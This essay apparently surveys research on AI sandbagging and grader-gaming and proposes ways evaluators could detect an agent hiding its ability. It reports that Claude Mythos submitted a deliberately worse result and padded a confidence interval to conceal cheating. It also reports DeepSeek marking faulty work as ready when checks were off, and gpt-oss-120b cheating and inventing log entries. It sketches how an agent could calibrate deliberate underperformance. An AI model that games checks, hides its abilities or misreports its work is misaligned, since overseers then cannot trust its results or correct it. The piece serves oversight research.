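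Taylor and colleagues tested detection more thoroughly. One team trained five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which didn't know the password, had to work out which ones these were. It classified one of the five models correctly. When it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

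Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved honest models too. The Connect Four trials have the same problem, because an agent that does more after its instructions change may have been holding back before, or the new instructions may be better.

### What a private harness would add

A password or a multiple-choice score is of little use on an open-ended task such as building a game-playing program. The agent itself may not know how good its work is unless it has a private harness.

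Suppose an agent wants to score below 50 on a set of 100 programming tasks, but knows only that it can solve between 50 and 90 of them. If it spoils half of its answers at random, it will score somewhere between 25 and 45. If 80 answers pass its own tests, and 90% of those are correct, it can submit 50 of the 80 unchanged, spoil the rest, and score about 45, plus or minus 2. In the Connect Four task, an agent could play its saved networks against each other and submit an older one. The trials provide no evidence that GPT-5.4 did this.

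The closest real case is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, had another model look for signs of underperformance, and reviewed 20 by hand. In one of them, Mythos had to train a model and predict some hidden values. It used administrator access to find the true values and the scoring code, then compared three candidates with mean squared errors of about 0, 0.89 and 3.71 (lower is better). Mythos submitted the one with 0.89 because a perfect result might look like cheating.

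The agent knew how good each candidate was and deliberately submitted a worse one. This didn't lower its score, because the task was pass or fail and all three candidates would have passed. Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the stated motive was to hide cheating, not ability. Anthropic still found the behaviour concerning and hadn't seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models, which may have found fewer opportunities to cheat.

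In a second case, an earlier version of Mythos had instructions not to read certain database records, but it accidentally searched too broadly and saw the answer, 0.917. To hide how it knew, it submitted that value with a wider confidence interval than it needed, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

Neither these two cases, nor the Connect Four trials, nor the experiments by Taylor and colleagues show an agent using its own tests to hide an ability. An agent may have a good reason to submit worse work. In four of the 20 transcripts Anthropic reviewed, Mythos found a way to cheat, rejected it on ethical grounds and submitted an honest answer that scored lower. At least one of these answers scored zero.

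### How beliefs about the grader change behaviour

An agent that underperforms to avoid some consequence must have beliefs about who is checking its work and how. Other 2026 experiments show that such beliefs can affect what agents do, although those agents were trying to look successful rather than weak.

In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a web chart appear in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. A supplied local test checked both conditions. The official pipeline normally did too, but that check was temporarily switched off. The model was told to mark the work as ready only if the pipeline succeeded.

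In one run, the agent had a legitimate version that took 224 milliseconds and another that took 143 but matched only 7.7% of the original output. It noted that the official pipeline wouldn't check the output, then marked the faulty version as ready. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs. The researchers restarted that run many times from just before the decision. When they added a notice that the official check was back on, the cheating stopped. A similar notice that the check was still off had little effect, so the agent was responding to whether the check was on, not just to being reminded of it.

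The agent knew that its local test was stricter than the official grader. An honest agent can use such a test to see that its work isn't finished, but a dishonest one can compare it with the grader to learn which faults the grader will miss.

The type of grader also mattered. In another task, agents had to set up a script that checked a project's code for type errors, then save their work without triggering it. The project already contained 258 type errors, and DeepSeek left them unfixed in 69 of 100 runs. It cheated less when the instructions mentioned a reviewer, and the drop was larger when the reviewer was a senior engineer than when it was a simple text-matching script. DeepSeek's reasoning included guesses about what the text-matching script would look for.

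An agent can claim success falsely because it believes it has succeeded, so fear of being caught doesn't explain every false claim. When the researchers made the chart task's local timings unreliable, DeepSeek often blamed slow readings on the noise and assumed that it had met the target. In restarts from one such run, it marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 cases. When told that the official check was back on, it did so in 55 of 57. An agent that knew it had failed would have had more reason to hold back. DeepSeek seems to have believed that noise explained the slow readings, and the poor harness made that easier to believe.

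Written reasoning doesn't always reveal such beliefs. Anthropic describes a training task in which Mythos wasn't allowed to use macros (small programs inside documents). It used them anyway and added an unused variable called `No_macro_used`, set to true. Its text never mentioned a grader, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced phrases about signalling compliance to possible checkers. Anthropic didn't test whether this activity caused the behaviour, and such translations can be wrong.

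### A theorem about predictable errors

Training can also teach a model to report its evaluator's beliefs rather than its own. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent will report what the evaluator would believe, even when the agent believes something else.

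Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and a model earns a reward whenever its answer matches the label. The engineer misses one subtle kind of bug 80% of the time, so on programs with that bug, answering "correct" earns the reward 80% of the time and answering "faulty" earns it only 20%. The model therefore maximizes its reward by answering "correct", even though it can tell that these programs are faulty.

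The honest answer would still score higher if the engineer missed the bug only 30% of the time, or if the engineer mislabeled 10% of all programs at random. A mistake is learnable, in the theorem's sense, only when the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth.

The reward depends only on matching the evaluator, so the best policy is to give the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept. An earlier theorem shows that an agent that performs optimally under every change in its circumstances must have an accurate model of the world. Such an agent can therefore identify the answer most likely to be true, but it gives a different one wherever the evaluator's mistake is learnable.

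The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- **Perfect ability.** The agent always follows the best possible policy. A real model may never learn the evaluator's mistakes, or may learn only the common ones.
- **One decision.** The agent answers a question and receives a reward, and its answer affects the reward in no other way. A coding agent runs tests, edits files and sometimes submits again after seeing a score, so the proof doesn't cover it directly.
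- **Shared concepts.** The question refers to something that both the agent and the developers can name, and it asks only for a value.
- **Reward for agreement.** The training reward comes entirely from the evaluator's judgement of the answer. Training that also rewarded signs of honesty inside the model would be a different case.

The first two assumptions limit the result most. It doesn't prove that today's coding agents report what their graders believe. It does show that better models won't remove the problem if the grader's errors are predictable, because a more capable model is better at predicting them.

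Friedl and colleagues also prove a weaker result for an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An honest agent and one that imitates the evaluator then give the same answers throughout training, so a training method that doesn't favor one capable agent over another may produce either. Dishonesty is therefore possible in this case, but not guaranteed as it is under the first theorem.

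Neither theorem predicts sandbagging, because an agent that earns its reward by satisfying the evaluator has no reason to score low. It might still understate its ability when asked. Suppose the evaluator wrongly believes that no agent can build a perfect Connect Four player in three hours. An agent that has learned to match the evaluator would then say its player isn't perfect, even if its own tests showed otherwise. This example is an inference from the theorem, not a result in the paper.

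### Comparing the best work with the submitted work

If an agent builds several candidates, tests them and submits a weak one, the better ones may still be in its workspace, where an evaluator could look for them. This is also an inference, and the sandbagging studies have not tested it as a method.

The scaffold would have to save every candidate along with its proxy score. After the run, the evaluator would grade them all, as researchers do to measure oracle selection. Showing sandbagging would also require evidence that the agent had reason to think a candidate it didn't submit was better. A better candidate in the workspace isn't enough, because noise alone produces a selection gap.

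| What the records show | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The submitted work had the best proxy score, but another candidate did better on the hidden tests | Noise or a poor harness |
| The agent rejected a candidate with a higher score because it relied on cheating | Honest restraint |
| The agent had a legitimate candidate with a much better proxy score and gave no good reason for rejecting it | Possible sandbagging |
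| The agent stopped while its proxy score was still rising | Early stopping, for an unknown reason |

On open-ended tasks, the third row would suggest that the agent had something better and avoided it, as a score far below chance does on a multiple-choice test. The agent might still have had a reason that it didn't write down, such as a preference for simpler code.

The scaffold, not the agent, has to produce the records. In another 2026 experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to find a secret number using 15 guesses and unreliable hints. It could also cheat by reading the file that contained the number. When the researchers told it a grader would check its log of guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs and invented log entries in 26 of those. When they told it a grader would review every command, it cheated much less.

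This comparison would also miss an agent that never builds a strong candidate: if GPT-5.4 held back by stopping early, its workspace would contain no better player. But the original instructions required agents to save checkpoints that allowed training to resume, so an evaluator could continue from GPT-5.4's last one for the two hours it left unused. If the player became much stronger, GPT-5.4 had stopped too soon, though this wouldn't show why. If it didn't improve, stopping was reasonable, and the unused time would be poor evidence of sandbagging.
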